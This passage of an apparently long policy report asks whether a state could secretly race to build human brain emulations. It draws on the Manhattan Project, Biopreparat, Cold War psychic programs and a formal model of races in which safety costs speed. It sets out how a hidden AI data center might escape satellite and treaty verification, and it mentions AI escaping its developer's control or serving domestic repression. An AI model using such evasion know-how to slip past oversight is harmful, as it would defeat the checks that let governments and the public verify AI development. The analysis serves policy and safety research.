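| Goal | a bomb that works | a complete DNA sequence | unsettled (a generic mind or a particular person) |
| Main difficulty in 1942, 1990 and 2026 | making enough material | sequencing cheaply | knowing which details matter |
| Test of success | an explosion | few errors and gaps | none agreed |
| Customer | the government | researchers and doctors | unclear |
| Feared rival | Germany | none at first, then a company | none known |

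The genome comparison works well for connectomics. Mapping a brain has a definite end, the cost per neuron is falling as the cost per DNA letter did, and rivals gain more from sharing than from repeating each other's work. The comparison is less encouraging for emulation, because biologists have had the genome for more than twenty years and still can't calculate everything a human cell will do from its DNA. Modelers could likewise have a finished brain map for a long time before they can emulate the brain.

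The genome project also shows that a race can start openly and without an enemy. In 1998 the company Celera announced that it would sequence the genome by itself within three years. The public laboratories moved up their schedule, and in June 2000 both sides announced rough drafts full of gaps. Other scientists did not fill the last 8 percent until 2022. Competition brought useful data sooner but lowered the standard for what counted as done. Gaps in a published sequence do little harm because anyone can fill them later, but gaps in an emulation might mean a damaged mind.

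### An AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. It proposed giving AI and cloud companies long-term government contracts and priority access to the supplies they need.

A year later, President Trump's executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science, compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission is much more open and much smaller than the wartime project. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes public research awards and shared computers and data from more than 15 agencies. The mission's published challenges include cancer, power grids and nuclear weapon parts, but not brain mapping.

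It is unclear what an AI Manhattan Project would add, because AI is already well funded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that some of the world's most powerful companies are already financing several such projects. As a share of GDP, the $400 billion that American companies committed to AI infrastructure in 2025 is more than three times the Manhattan Project's spending at its peak. A state program would mainly bring central control and secrecy. By contrast, a state could multiply funding for emulation a thousandfold, but the science isn't advanced enough to use that much money.

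Wellerstein objects to the Manhattan Project's secrecy. It kept nearly all of Congress from knowing what the money was for and hid the rising cost and the change of purpose from deterring Germany to bombing Japan, but it failed to keep out Soviet spies. This criticism applies fully to a secret emulation program, which would have the same freedom to overspend and would let officials decide without public debate what purpose emulated people would serve.

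Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt by hacking its data centers or, if necessary, bombing them. An emulation program would face the same threat in its final stage, when it needed tens of thousands of chips in one place. The threat would be weaker earlier on, because a hall of microscopes looks like medical research and a finished brain map is easy to copy and hide.

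*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence defeats itself. If the technology really would let its owner overpower everyone else, rivals have a reason to attack before it is finished. A hurried developer might also lose control of it, or keep control and use it against democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would be better off if all held back, and that states race only because they don't trust each other to do so.

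The argument about attack applies to emulation only to the extent that rivals believe it would bring dominance, and few if any believe that today. The argument about democracy applies more directly, because the loyal copies Shulman describes could staff an army and a police force. Whether a human mind in software would be easier to control than other AI is a separate question.

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what the winner would do next. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year before China. China would then know that AGI is possible and hurry to catch up, and the United States would lose its lead unless it was prepared to stop China by force or strike a deal. Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once they knew that Germany had no bomb, since building one guaranteed that the Soviet Union would want one too.

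All the AI chips in the world could run only about 2,000 emulations. A state that won the race today could therefore staff one laboratory roughly the size of Los Alamos, and it would have to shut down everyone's AI to do so.

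## Could a state keep an emulation program secret?

A program the size of the Manhattan Project would be difficult to hide, but a state might not have to hide all of it. It could hide the program's existence, purpose, or progress. A brain-mapping institute could operate openly while only its directors knew that the government wanted emulations.

### What would outsiders notice?

| What the program needs | Possible sign | Innocent explanation |
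|---|---|---|
| Specialists | well-known scientists stop publishing | a company hired them |
| Microscopes | very large orders from a few makers | a brain atlas for medicine |
| Brain tissue | more demand for animals and donated brains | research on dementia |
| Storage | huge purchases of drives or tape | cloud computing |
| AI chips | new power lines and cooling towers | an AI data center |

Specialists would be the hardest part of the program to recruit secretly, because the field is so small that a foreign analyst could keep a list of everyone in it. The analyst could start with the 39 experts whom Zanichelli and colleagues thank by name in their acknowledgments.

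One scientist who stops publishing for a year is weak evidence of a secret program. A researcher who averages two papers a year, published at random times, has about a one in seven chance of publishing none in a given year. The chance that ten such researchers all publish nothing in the same year is about one in 500 million ($e^{-20}$) if their gaps are independent. But gaps often have a common cause, such as a funding cut or a new employer. If the secretive startup Flourish hired ten connectomics researchers, they might stop publishing just as they would if an army hired them.

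Buying microscopes would attract attention only for a human brain scan. According to the 2026 analysis, finishing one in a year would take an estimated 190,000 electron microscopes or 16,000 light microscopes. Only a few companies make high-end electron microscopes, and they would almost certainly notice such an order. Scanning a mouse brain in a year would take about 80 electron microscopes or seven light microscopes. A medical research campus could buy seven light microscopes without raising suspicion.

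A program would need very little human tissue. The mapped cubic millimeter of human cortex came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy, and brain banks already collect whole brains from donors. One well-preserved brain might be enough for the first scan.

Storing the images would take far more space than storing the tissue. An uncompressed scan of a human brain could fill roughly all the hard drives the world produces in a year. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent methods can compress such images by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the scan to roughly 10 to 20 exabytes (10 to 20 million terabytes). A large cloud company could store that among its other data.

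### Hiding one data center among many

A data center with the 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips needed for one human emulation would be just large enough for satellites to find reliably, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might enforce a treaty on AI.

A center with 10,000 of these chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a small building. In one test, software analyzing satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A center with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt detection threshold comes from a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

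Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could hide a data center with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger size would be difficult. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in its count to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a more thorough search would leave about a million unaccounted for. If one state had all of those, it could run 25 to 100 human emulations.

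A hidden data center might not need the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much.

Running the emulation in an ordinary AI data center would be simpler. Satellites can show how much heat a building gives off, but not whether its chips are running a language model or a brain emulation. Someone inside might reveal the program. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors as possible sources of information about a secret data center. But a cooling technician probably wouldn't know that the program involved a brain.

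*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that secret AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because it needs few chips and nothing else with a notable physical footprint. Slicing and imaging brains should be easier to detect than AI research, but modeling them would not be, because a small team could download public brain maps and recordings and work on them in an office.

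### The bomb and the missing papers

The Manhattan Project kept its purpose out of the newspapers, although anyone living near Oak Ridge could see that the government was building enormous factories. In June 1943 the US Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy or uranium, and nearly all of them complied. Most of the workers didn't know what they were making.

The project kept its secret from the public despite many leaks. Its security officers handled more than 1,500 cases in which someone had passed classified information to an unauthorized person. In most of them, the recipient presumably didn't understand the information's importance or had no way to spread it.

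The United States failed to keep its atomic bomb program secret from the Soviet Union, its main rival after the war. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass passed information from Los Alamos to the Soviets, and Fuchs described the plutonium bomb in detail before the first test. Stalin knew about the American program years before Harry Truman, who learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

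A Soviet physicist also worked out that the program existed without help from spies. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, so he knew the subject well enough to find their absence strange. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb.

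Flerov sent the physicist Igor Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. When he got no reply, he wrote to Stalin. But Soviet intelligence had already heard of the British and American work shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. An archive's summary of a later letter by Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, attributes Stalin's decision to start a small program in late 1942 or early 1943 to both Soviet scientists and the intelligence reports. So Flerov's letter probably helped, but it was not the first or only warning.

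Flerov's method could reveal that a program existed and suggest its purpose, but not how much progress it had made. It might work better on emulation than on AI, because a few missing authors would stand out in such a small field. But a government that knew about Flerov would avoid a sudden silence. It could let its scientists keep publishing dull but genuine results instead of stopping publication by contract or secrecy order.

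### A weapons program inside civilian science

The Soviet Union later used a similar disguise for biological weapons. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, and within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that secretly developed them. Biopreparat's institutes were publicly known, and some did make vaccines and medicines. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, said it had employed about 30,000 people. Managers told many of the staff that the secret work was for defense.

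American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory was outside Biopreparat but part of the wider weapons program. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading expert on biological weapons, found their account plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, his team visited the city and showed that the account was false by mapping where the victims had been.

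A senior insider exposed Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a business trip to France. He described a program much larger than Western agencies had believed. Britain and the United States complained to Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and their inspectors visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts denied everything. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. Boris Yeltsin admitted the same year that the program had existed.

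Biopreparat hid its purpose for about 15 years, though some people suspected it. An emulation program would be more like Biopreparat than like the atomic bomb project, because brain maps have real medical uses, as vaccines do. Foreign visitors to a brain-mapping institute could see every microscope and still have no evidence of a plan to run human minds on computers. But the Soviet Union controlled its press and borders, and it had many microbiologists. A democracy would lack that control, and no country has many specialists in emulation.

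### How long do secrets last?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. Suppose $N$ people know it, and each has a chance $p$ of exposing it in a given year, whether by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is $1-(1-p)^N$. Grimes uses this as a constant yearly rate, so the chance of exposure within $t$ years is

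$$L = 1 - e^{-t\,[1-(1-p)^N]}.$$

He estimated $p$ from three secrets that came out: the internet surveillance program PRISM, run by the National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and bad forensic science at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for $p$. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA employees and six years of secrecy, which gives a $p$ of 4.09 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee estimate is almost the same, but the FBI estimate is 60 times higher.

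Over ten years, the lowest and highest estimates lead to very different conclusions.

| People who know | Chance of exposure, lowest $p$ | Chance of exposure, highest $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 percent | 68 percent |
| 5,000 | 18 percent | over 99 percent |

Grimes used the lowest estimate to favor the secret-keepers. Even then, only about 1,250 people could know about a program if its risk of exposure was to stay below 5 percent over ten years, or about 630 over twenty.

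A real program would probably start small and grow. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), gives a version of the formula in which the number of people who know the secret changes over time. If 200 people know for the first five years and 5,000 for the next five, the chance of exposure is about 10 percent, nearly all of it from the second period.

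The most damaging criticism, from Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), is that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so an estimate of $p$ based only on exposed secrets may be much too high. Grimes acknowledges this possibility but thinks his other assumptions more than make up for it.

One of those assumptions pushes the estimate the other way. Grimes counted everyone at the NSA, though most of them probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, the same calculation would make $p$ a hundred times higher. We have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

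Hagen also objects that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so the study was hardly a secret in the usual sense. The philosopher M Dentith points out that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing they exposed. Hagen considers this only a partial objection, because all three worked inside or close to the institutions involved and so were more likely than others to find out.

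The model also assumes that any leak exposes the program, which the Manhattan Project's 1,500 leak cases contradict. Biopreparat stayed secret longer than the model predicts. With 30,000 people, it had only about an 18 percent chance of staying secret for 15 years, even at the lowest $p$. Either few of its staff knew enough to expose it, or Soviet citizens were less likely to talk, or it was lucky.

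For these reasons, the 2 and 18 percent figures are poor forecasts. They are more useful for comparing programs, because one with ten times as many people has roughly ten times the risk, as long as the risk is small. They also leave out spies, satellites and people like Flerov. A rival government could learn about an emulation program many years before the public did, and that discovery alone could start a race.

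### Could one project go all the way in secret?

Some opponents of emulation research argue that no project could get from today's science to a human emulation without leaks. The work would take many years and cover many fields, and AI companies would want its partial results long before it was finished. People would change jobs and take what they knew with them, and outsiders would learn what to try from even a rumor that some method worked.

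A secret program can use outside science without exposing itself, by reading journals, downloading connectomes and buying software while publishing nothing. The Manhattan Project started from published physics, and Biopreparat's scientists learned much of their genetic engineering from Western papers.

A secret program runs into difficulty when published science isn't enough, because it then has to hire people who might know more, do the research itself or wait for others to do it. Published science isn't yet enough for emulation. To find out which biological details matter, Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to combine wiring maps, molecular data and recordings from the same individual animals, in worms, zebrafish and flies. They also want experiments that switch particular neurons on or off. Few laboratories can do more than one or two of these things well.

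Three secret projects the size of IARPA's MICrONS could need almost as many people as work in the whole field. A program could train newcomers instead, but that would take years, and few outside experts would be available to catch their mistakes. So the argument is convincing for a program that starts today and tries to do everything itself.

The argument is weaker for a program that waits for open science to do most of the work. Suppose open science had produced good mouse emulations and a cheap way to scan brains, and lacked only a method for inferring what human neurons do from their structure. A small team might find that method and keep it secret. Even people who doubt that a closed project could work today accept that it would be more feasible if others had already worked out how the brain learns and the project mainly had to fill in the human data.

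Sufficiently advanced AI could also make a secret program much smaller and shorter, perhaps only a year or two long. If 500 people had to keep the secret for two years, the chance of exposure would be 0.4 percent by Grimes's lowest estimate and about 21 percent by his highest.

### Which stage could a state hide?

Brain modeling would be the easiest stage to hide. One or two hundred people could do the work with public data and a few hundred chips, and a government could probably hide the team from the public for ten years or more. A foreign intelligence service might find out within a year or two if the team included well-known scientists, but it might see no sign of a team made up mostly of young programmers and AI systems.

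A state could image mouse or monkey brains in an open laboratory and hide only the purpose of the work. Medical research would be an excellent cover because much of the work would be real medical research. Judging by Biopreparat, the Soviet agency that developed biological weapons under civilian cover, a closed state might keep the purpose secret for 10 to 15 years. A democracy would probably have less time, since legislators would ask about the budget and reporters could talk to former employees.

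Scanning a whole human brain would be much harder to disguise. Thousands of microscopes would need buildings, suppliers and trained operators, and foreign governments would probably hear about them within months. The state could present the scan as a medical atlas, but no medical purpose requires a map of every synapse in a human brain within a year. The hurry would make people suspicious, so this cover might last only a year or two. A slower scan with fewer microscopes would look less suspicious, but it would delay the program.

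The first emulation could run inside an AI data center for years without satellite images revealing it. Its owners could hide their progress until someone leaked it or the emulations' work became too good to explain any other way.

If modeling is the last bottleneck, a foreign government that watched only for new buildings and large equipment orders could miss the decisive discovery. It might first learn of the program when the microscopes for the human scan arrived, perhaps a year or two before the first emulation ran.

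## How often have states secretly pursued speculative mind technologies?

A state might be able to hide a small team of brain modelers, but it would also have to want one even though most experts thought the goal was decades away. Governments made similar bets during the Cold War, when the United States, the Soviet Union and China all funded work on controlling minds or on mental powers that most scientists thought did not exist.

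| | MKUltra (US) | Remote viewing (US) | Parapsychology and "psychotronics" (USSR) | "Exceptional functions" (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | fear of communist brainwashing | reports of Soviet psychic research | false story about an American submarine | news stories about a boy |
| Budget | about $10 million | about $20 million | unknown, perhaps much larger | unknown |
| Years | 1953 to 1964, successors to the early 1970s | 1972 to 1995 | about 1960 to 1991 | 1979 to the late 1990s |
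| Secrecy | very high | very high | partly open, military work secret | mostly open |
| Result | no reliable mind control | no useful intelligence | no known weapon | no confirmed powers |
| End | inspector's report | outside review | ruling against pseudoscience, Soviet collapse | public criticism |

### MKUltra and the fear of brainwashing

In the early 1950s, some American prisoners in Korea falsely confessed to germ warfare, and the CIA feared that communist states had learned to control minds. In 1953 it started MKUltra, a program of research on drugs, hypnosis and other ways of influencing behavior. The fullest public account is the record of a U.S. Senate hearing, *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977). Surviving papers listed 149 subprojects, involving 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions. Eight subprojects dealt with hypnosis and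 one with extrasensory perception. In at least six, researchers gave drugs to people without their knowledge. Frank Olson, who worked for the Army, fell to his death from a New York hotel window in 1953, about a week after the CIA secretly gave him LSD.

The usual estimate of MKUltra's cost is about $10 million. Kernbach (2013), in *Unconventional research in USSR and Russia*, gives $87.5 million, which is probably the same sum adjusted for inflation.

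John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist, told the senators that brainwashing was the most compelling reason he took part in the work. He and his colleagues had become fairly sure that skilled interrogation, not drugs, had made the prisoners confess. Yet the CIA kept testing drugs on unsuspecting people until its inspector general objected in 1963. Related research continued under other names into the early 1970s.

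The CIA would have had trouble recognizing even a success. Senator Edward Kennedy noted that the agents who watched the drug tests were not qualified scientific observers and could seldom reach their subjects after the first few hours. The inspector general found that the program kept no records of how it planned and approved tests. In January 1973 the CIA destroyed most of the program's files. The list of subprojects survives only because a budget office had stored seven boxes of financial papers in an unexpected place.

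### How a false story came back as a threat

In February 1960 a French magazine falsely reported that the US Navy had tested telepathy aboard the submarine Nautilus. That April, Leonid Vasilev, a physiologist in Leningrad, told leading Soviet scientists about the supposed American tests and urged them to resume telepathy research, which Stalin's government had stopped. The state soon funded a laboratory for him.

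Twelve years later, the Soviet work alarmed the Americans. *Controlled Offensive Behavior* (LaMothe, 1972), a classified study for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), reported that the Soviet Union had at least 20 centers for parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, with a budget of about $21 million a year. John LaMothe, an Army captain in medical intelligence, concluded that Soviet knowledge of the subject might be superior. He warned that the Soviets might eventually be able to read secret documents, kill American officials or disable spacecraft, all from a distance, though he thought they were more likely to learn to mold the thoughts of American leaders.

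LaMothe's evidence was very weak. His sources for the budget were the Congressional Record, a popular book called *Psychic Discoveries Behind the Iron Curtain*, and an unsolicited proposal from a company that wanted to sell research services to the government. He also cited the company's proposal for his claim that the Soviet military and the KGB were the main force behind the research. He took a prediction that hypnotized Soviet spies would send their spirits into foreign offices from the National Enquirer, a tabloid. LaMothe even recounted the Nautilus story and the Navy's denial, so he knew that a doubtful report about a rival had helped start the Soviet program.

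Six months later, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US military, checked the same claims. Van Dyke and Juncosa (1973), in *Paranormal Phenomena*, started from the average cost of Soviet research, which was 2,700 rubles per employee. The reported budget was 12 to 20 million rubles, enough to employ

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{2{,}700} \approx 4{,}400 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{20{,}000{,}000}{2{,}700} \approx 7{,}400$$

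people. Spread over 20 centers, that would be a few hundred at each, and no Western visitor had seen anything close to that. Van Dyke and Juncosa called the budget figure "grossly inflated" and judged the visible efforts of the two countries to be roughly equal. The American effort consisted mostly of private work costing several hundred thousand dollars a year. They also hinted that a real American program might raise Soviet funding, as the imaginary one had.

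By then the CIA was already paying for psychic research at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. The website of the book *How the Hippies Saved Physics* credits LaMothe's study with helping to prompt this funding. Since the first money came in 1972, the study probably did more to keep the program going than to start it.

### Twenty-three years of remote viewing

SRI mainly studied remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe a distant place or hidden object without using the senses. In a typical experiment, a viewer described a target that someone else had picked, and a judge tried to identify the target among several from the description. Harold Puthoff, a physicist who helped start the work, says it received highly classified funding for more than two decades. The Army and the DIA also employed their own viewers, in a program whose last code name was Stargate. Kernbach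 puts the cost at about $20 million, or less than $1 million a year.

SRI International, as the institute later called itself, reviewed 25,449 of its own trials from 1973 to 1988. It calculated odds of $2 \times 10^{20}$ to 1 against getting the results by luck, and called this "convincing, if not conclusive" evidence of psychic functioning. But the calculation rules out only luck, and with so many trials, a tiny flaw can produce enormous odds. If every trial had been a yes-or-no guess, viewers would have needed to be right only about 53 percent of the time to reach those odds. A few stray clues in the transcripts, such as a remark about the previous day's target, might help a judge that much.

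The government had paid for an independent critique years earlier. Snyder and Snyder (1979), in *Summary and Critical Evaluation of Research in Remote Viewing*, searched all the American research they could find, including unpublished work, for sources of error and misinterpretation. They recommended better procedures, and the program continued for another 16 years.

Secret programs on each side also became evidence for the other. *Soviet and East European Parapsychology Research* (1977), a US intelligence paper, cited recent American research, presumably including the work American agencies were funding at SRI, as a sign that psychic abilities might have military uses. It also described a classified Soviet program under the Ministry of Defense. An official who read the paper would have had two reasons to continue, although neither country had demonstrated a practical use.

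In 1995, at the request of Congress, the CIA commissioned an outside evaluation, and its two main experts disagreed. The statistician Jessica Utts considered psychic functioning well established and saw little benefit in more experiments designed to prove it. In *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, the psychologist Ray Hyman (1995) accepted that luck did not explain the results, but pointed out that independent laboratories had not reproduced them and that hidden flaws might remain.

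Without having to settle this argument, the final report, *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995), found that nobody had ever used remote viewing to guide an intelligence operation, because the descriptions were too vague. The CIA ended the program. An agency could have checked its usefulness this way after five years instead of 23.

### The Soviet and Chinese programs

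The Soviet record is the hardest to judge. Kernbach found that the state funded some areas of parapsychology and blocked others, but he had no data on several kinds of work by the KGB and the Ministry of Defense. From the 1970s, some researchers worked on psychotronics, including supposed devices for influencing minds from a distance.

The Moscow Times' *Report Soviets Used Top Secret Psychotronic Weapons* says the 1991 Soviet budget mentioned 500 million rubles for "psychological warfare technology" over an unspecified number of years. That phrase could also cover drugs, propaganda equipment and much else, but if all the money went to psychotronics, the Soviet program was far larger than the American ones. The figure in Gizmodo's *Soviets Spent $1 Billion on "Unconventional" Science and Mind Control* may be a similar sum converted at an official exchange rate that greatly overvalued the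 ruble.

No psychotronic weapon has come to light. A July 1991 resolution, backed by physicists in the Academy of Sciences, condemned the use of state money for pseudoscience, according to a summary of Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Scientists Divided Over Validity of Psychological Weapons* (1991). The Soviet Union collapsed that December. *Overview of Current Parapsychology Research in the Former Soviet Union*, based on visits in 1992 and 1993, describes laboratories where people tried to use their minds to influence heat sensors, electronic noise, cells and plant seeds.

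China's program began with 1979 newspaper stories about Tang Yu, a boy who could supposedly read with his ears, rather than with a report about a rival. Researchers were soon testing other children. Qian Xuesen, the physicist who led China's rocket program, became the movement's most powerful supporter. Yu Guangyuan, a senior science official, led the opposition.

Zha and McConnell report in *Parapsychology in the People's Republic of China* that a joint test of the country's best-known psychics was inconclusive, and that the Communist Party then ordered both sides to stop arguing in public. The order protected the research much as secrecy protected remote viewing, though the Chinese research had never been very secret. According to a chronology in *Parapsychology in the Soviet Union*, American and Canadian visitors attended five technical meetings in October 1981, the same month the State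 Science Commission set up a group to study the subject. By 1988 China had three research centers for psychic powers. Criticism intensified from 1995, until opponents were calling all of the research pseudoscience (He 1998).

### Why the programs lasted so long

In the two American cases and the Soviet one, officials acted partly because they thought a rival was ahead, which made a small program look like cheap insurance. Suppose an official thought a rival's psychic spies would cost the country $1 billion and a research program would prevent the loss. A program costing $900,000 a year would be worth funding if the chance of that loss was at least about one in a thousand each year. Few officials would feel confident enough to put the chance lower.

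Failure hardly affects this reasoning, because even if American viewers did badly, the Soviets might still have better ones. Outside scientists could have explained why the results were weak, but secrecy kept most of them from seeing the data. The people who did see it often depended on the program for their jobs. The budgets were also so small that senior officials would have saved little by cancelling the program.

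Small budgets also let the American programs continue for years without anyone having to persuade Congress or a president that they deserved a crash program. Such a request would have invited the kind of scrutiny that eventually ended them.

### What base rate does this support?

We can't tell from these four cases how often states fund speculative mind technologies, because nobody has counted the proposals that agencies rejected. The cases do suggest that weak evidence and an alleged rival can be enough to start a small program.

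They are also some guide to how often such programs expand. None of the four clearly became a crash program. A simple way to estimate a rate from so few cases is Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

$$\frac{0+1}{4+2} \approx 17\%.$$

If the 500 million rubles really went to psychotronics and the Soviet program counts as an expansion, the estimate rises to 33 percent. Even if it doesn't count, four cases are weak evidence. If each program had a 50 percent chance of expanding, there would still be about a 6 percent chance that none of them did. The cases also influenced one another, so they provide less information than four independent cases would.

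The record is also limited to programs that somebody exposed or declassified. Any that are still missing were probably small, though a large program can also hide its purpose, as Biopreparat did.

Brain emulation differs from telepathy mainly in having far better scientific support. Scientists accept that brains produce behavior, and researchers can already predict some of a fly's reactions from its wiring. A small study is therefore easier to justify and might find something. Agencies are much more likely to expand a program that works, as the United States did once its uranium research looked promising.

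But better science also gives officials good reasons to stop at a small study. A competent team would probably report that a human emulation is decades away, that advanced AI will come first, and that most of the useful data is free. Officials would then have to ask for billions of dollars to expand the program, whereas a remote-viewing program needed little more than a few viewers and a quiet room.

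A small covert study might employ up to a few dozen people and cost a few million dollars a year. The chance that at least one major power runs one in the next twenty years is perhaps two in three. If one does, the chance that it grows into a secret program costing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in that time is perhaps one in twenty. This estimate is well below the 17 percent from Laplace's rule because of the cost and the competition from AI. Together, these guesses give a large covert program about a 3 percent chance. An unexpected success in brain modeling would quickly raise that chance.

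A small study could still do harm if a rival heard about it. An analyst as credulous as LaMothe could already write an alarming report on emulation from public sources. The report might cite Eon Systems' "uploaded" fly, an Eon investor's mistaken claim that scientists had mapped a whole mouse brain, and the US allegation about Chinese "brain-control weaponry". A rumor of a secret study would make the report much more persuasive, and the rival would probably start a small secret study of its own.

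## Would a technology built from human minds make racing safer?

If two governments each turned a small secret study into a large program, both would be tempted to take safety shortcuts. Some writers think such shortcuts would be less dangerous with emulations than with other kinds of AI, because an emulation would start out with human motives. But a safer technology also gives racers less reason to be careful. In a simple model of a race, a technology that is only somewhat safer can make disaster more likely.

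### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) designed the model in *Racing to the Precipice* for AI, but they write that it also applies to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Each side has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a side down, so its score is $c - s$, and the side with the highest score wins. The winner's technology then causes a disaster for everyone with probability $1 - s$.

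Each side values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity, or how much worse it considers that win than its own. A side doesn't care who wins safely if $e$ is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if $e$ is 1.

Suppose two sides both know that the leader is ahead by $D = 0.3$, and enmity is 0.5. If both choose complete safety, the leader wins and the follower gets a payoff of 0.5. But the follower can cut its safety to just under 0.7, win, and raise its expected payoff to almost 0.7. The leader then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and the follower cuts again.

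The cutting stops when the follower would rather lose than take more risk. If the leader's safety is $s$, the follower has to go down to $s - D$ to draw level. Winning there is worth $s - D$, and letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The two are equal when

$$s - D = (1-e)\,s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{D}{e},$$

or 1 if $D/e$ is larger than 1. In the example, the leader ends up at 0.6 and the follower at 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If enmity were 0.3 or less, the leader could afford complete safety. If it were 1, the risk would be 70 percent.

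### Information and the number of rivals

In this model, a race is usually more dangerous when the sides know more. The table shows results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for sides with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2.

| What each side knows | Disaster risk, two sides | Disaster risk, five sides |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
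| only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A side that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak side wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is known, the leader takes large risks whenever the second side is close behind, which happens more often than all sides being weak. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for everyone's capability to be known. Extra rivals can also reduce the risk when each side knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak side is less likely to beat more rivals.

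Once the model includes luck, keeping emulation programs secret can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, assume that a higher score improves a side's chances without guaranteeing a win. They call a race decisive if a small lead almost settles it. In their model, public information about capabilities adds to the danger in a very decisive race between bitter rivals, but reduces it in a less decisive one, because sides that are far apart learn this and compete less.

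Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many intercontinental missiles they had, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

An emulation race today would not be very decisive, since nobody knows which approach will work. So governments would probably be safer if they knew how little progress their rivals had made. This could change near the end, if brain modeling were solved and only scanning remained, because each side could then calculate how many microscopes it needed to win.

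Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favor publishing emulation technology openly. They argue that openness would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, and perhaps more dangerous if they can't.

### What if shortcuts are less dangerous?

We can extend Armstrong and colleagues' model to a case their paper does not cover, where the technology itself becomes safer. Let the probability of disaster be $h(1-s)$, where $h$ is between 0 and 1. At $h = 1$ this is the original model, and at $h = 0.5$ the same shortcuts are half as likely to cause disaster.

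The follower again compares winning with losing, and is indifferent when

$$1 - h(1 - s + D) = (1-e)\,[\,1 - h(1-s)\,].$$

Solving for the leader's safety gives $s = D/e - (1-h)/h$. But the follower cannot go below zero safety, so the leader never needs to go below $D$ to stay ahead. The leader's safety is therefore

$$s = \max\left(D,\ \frac{D}{e} - \frac{1-h}{h}\right),$$

again with a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is as follows.

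| Danger of shortcuts ($h$) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 52% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 14% | 14% |

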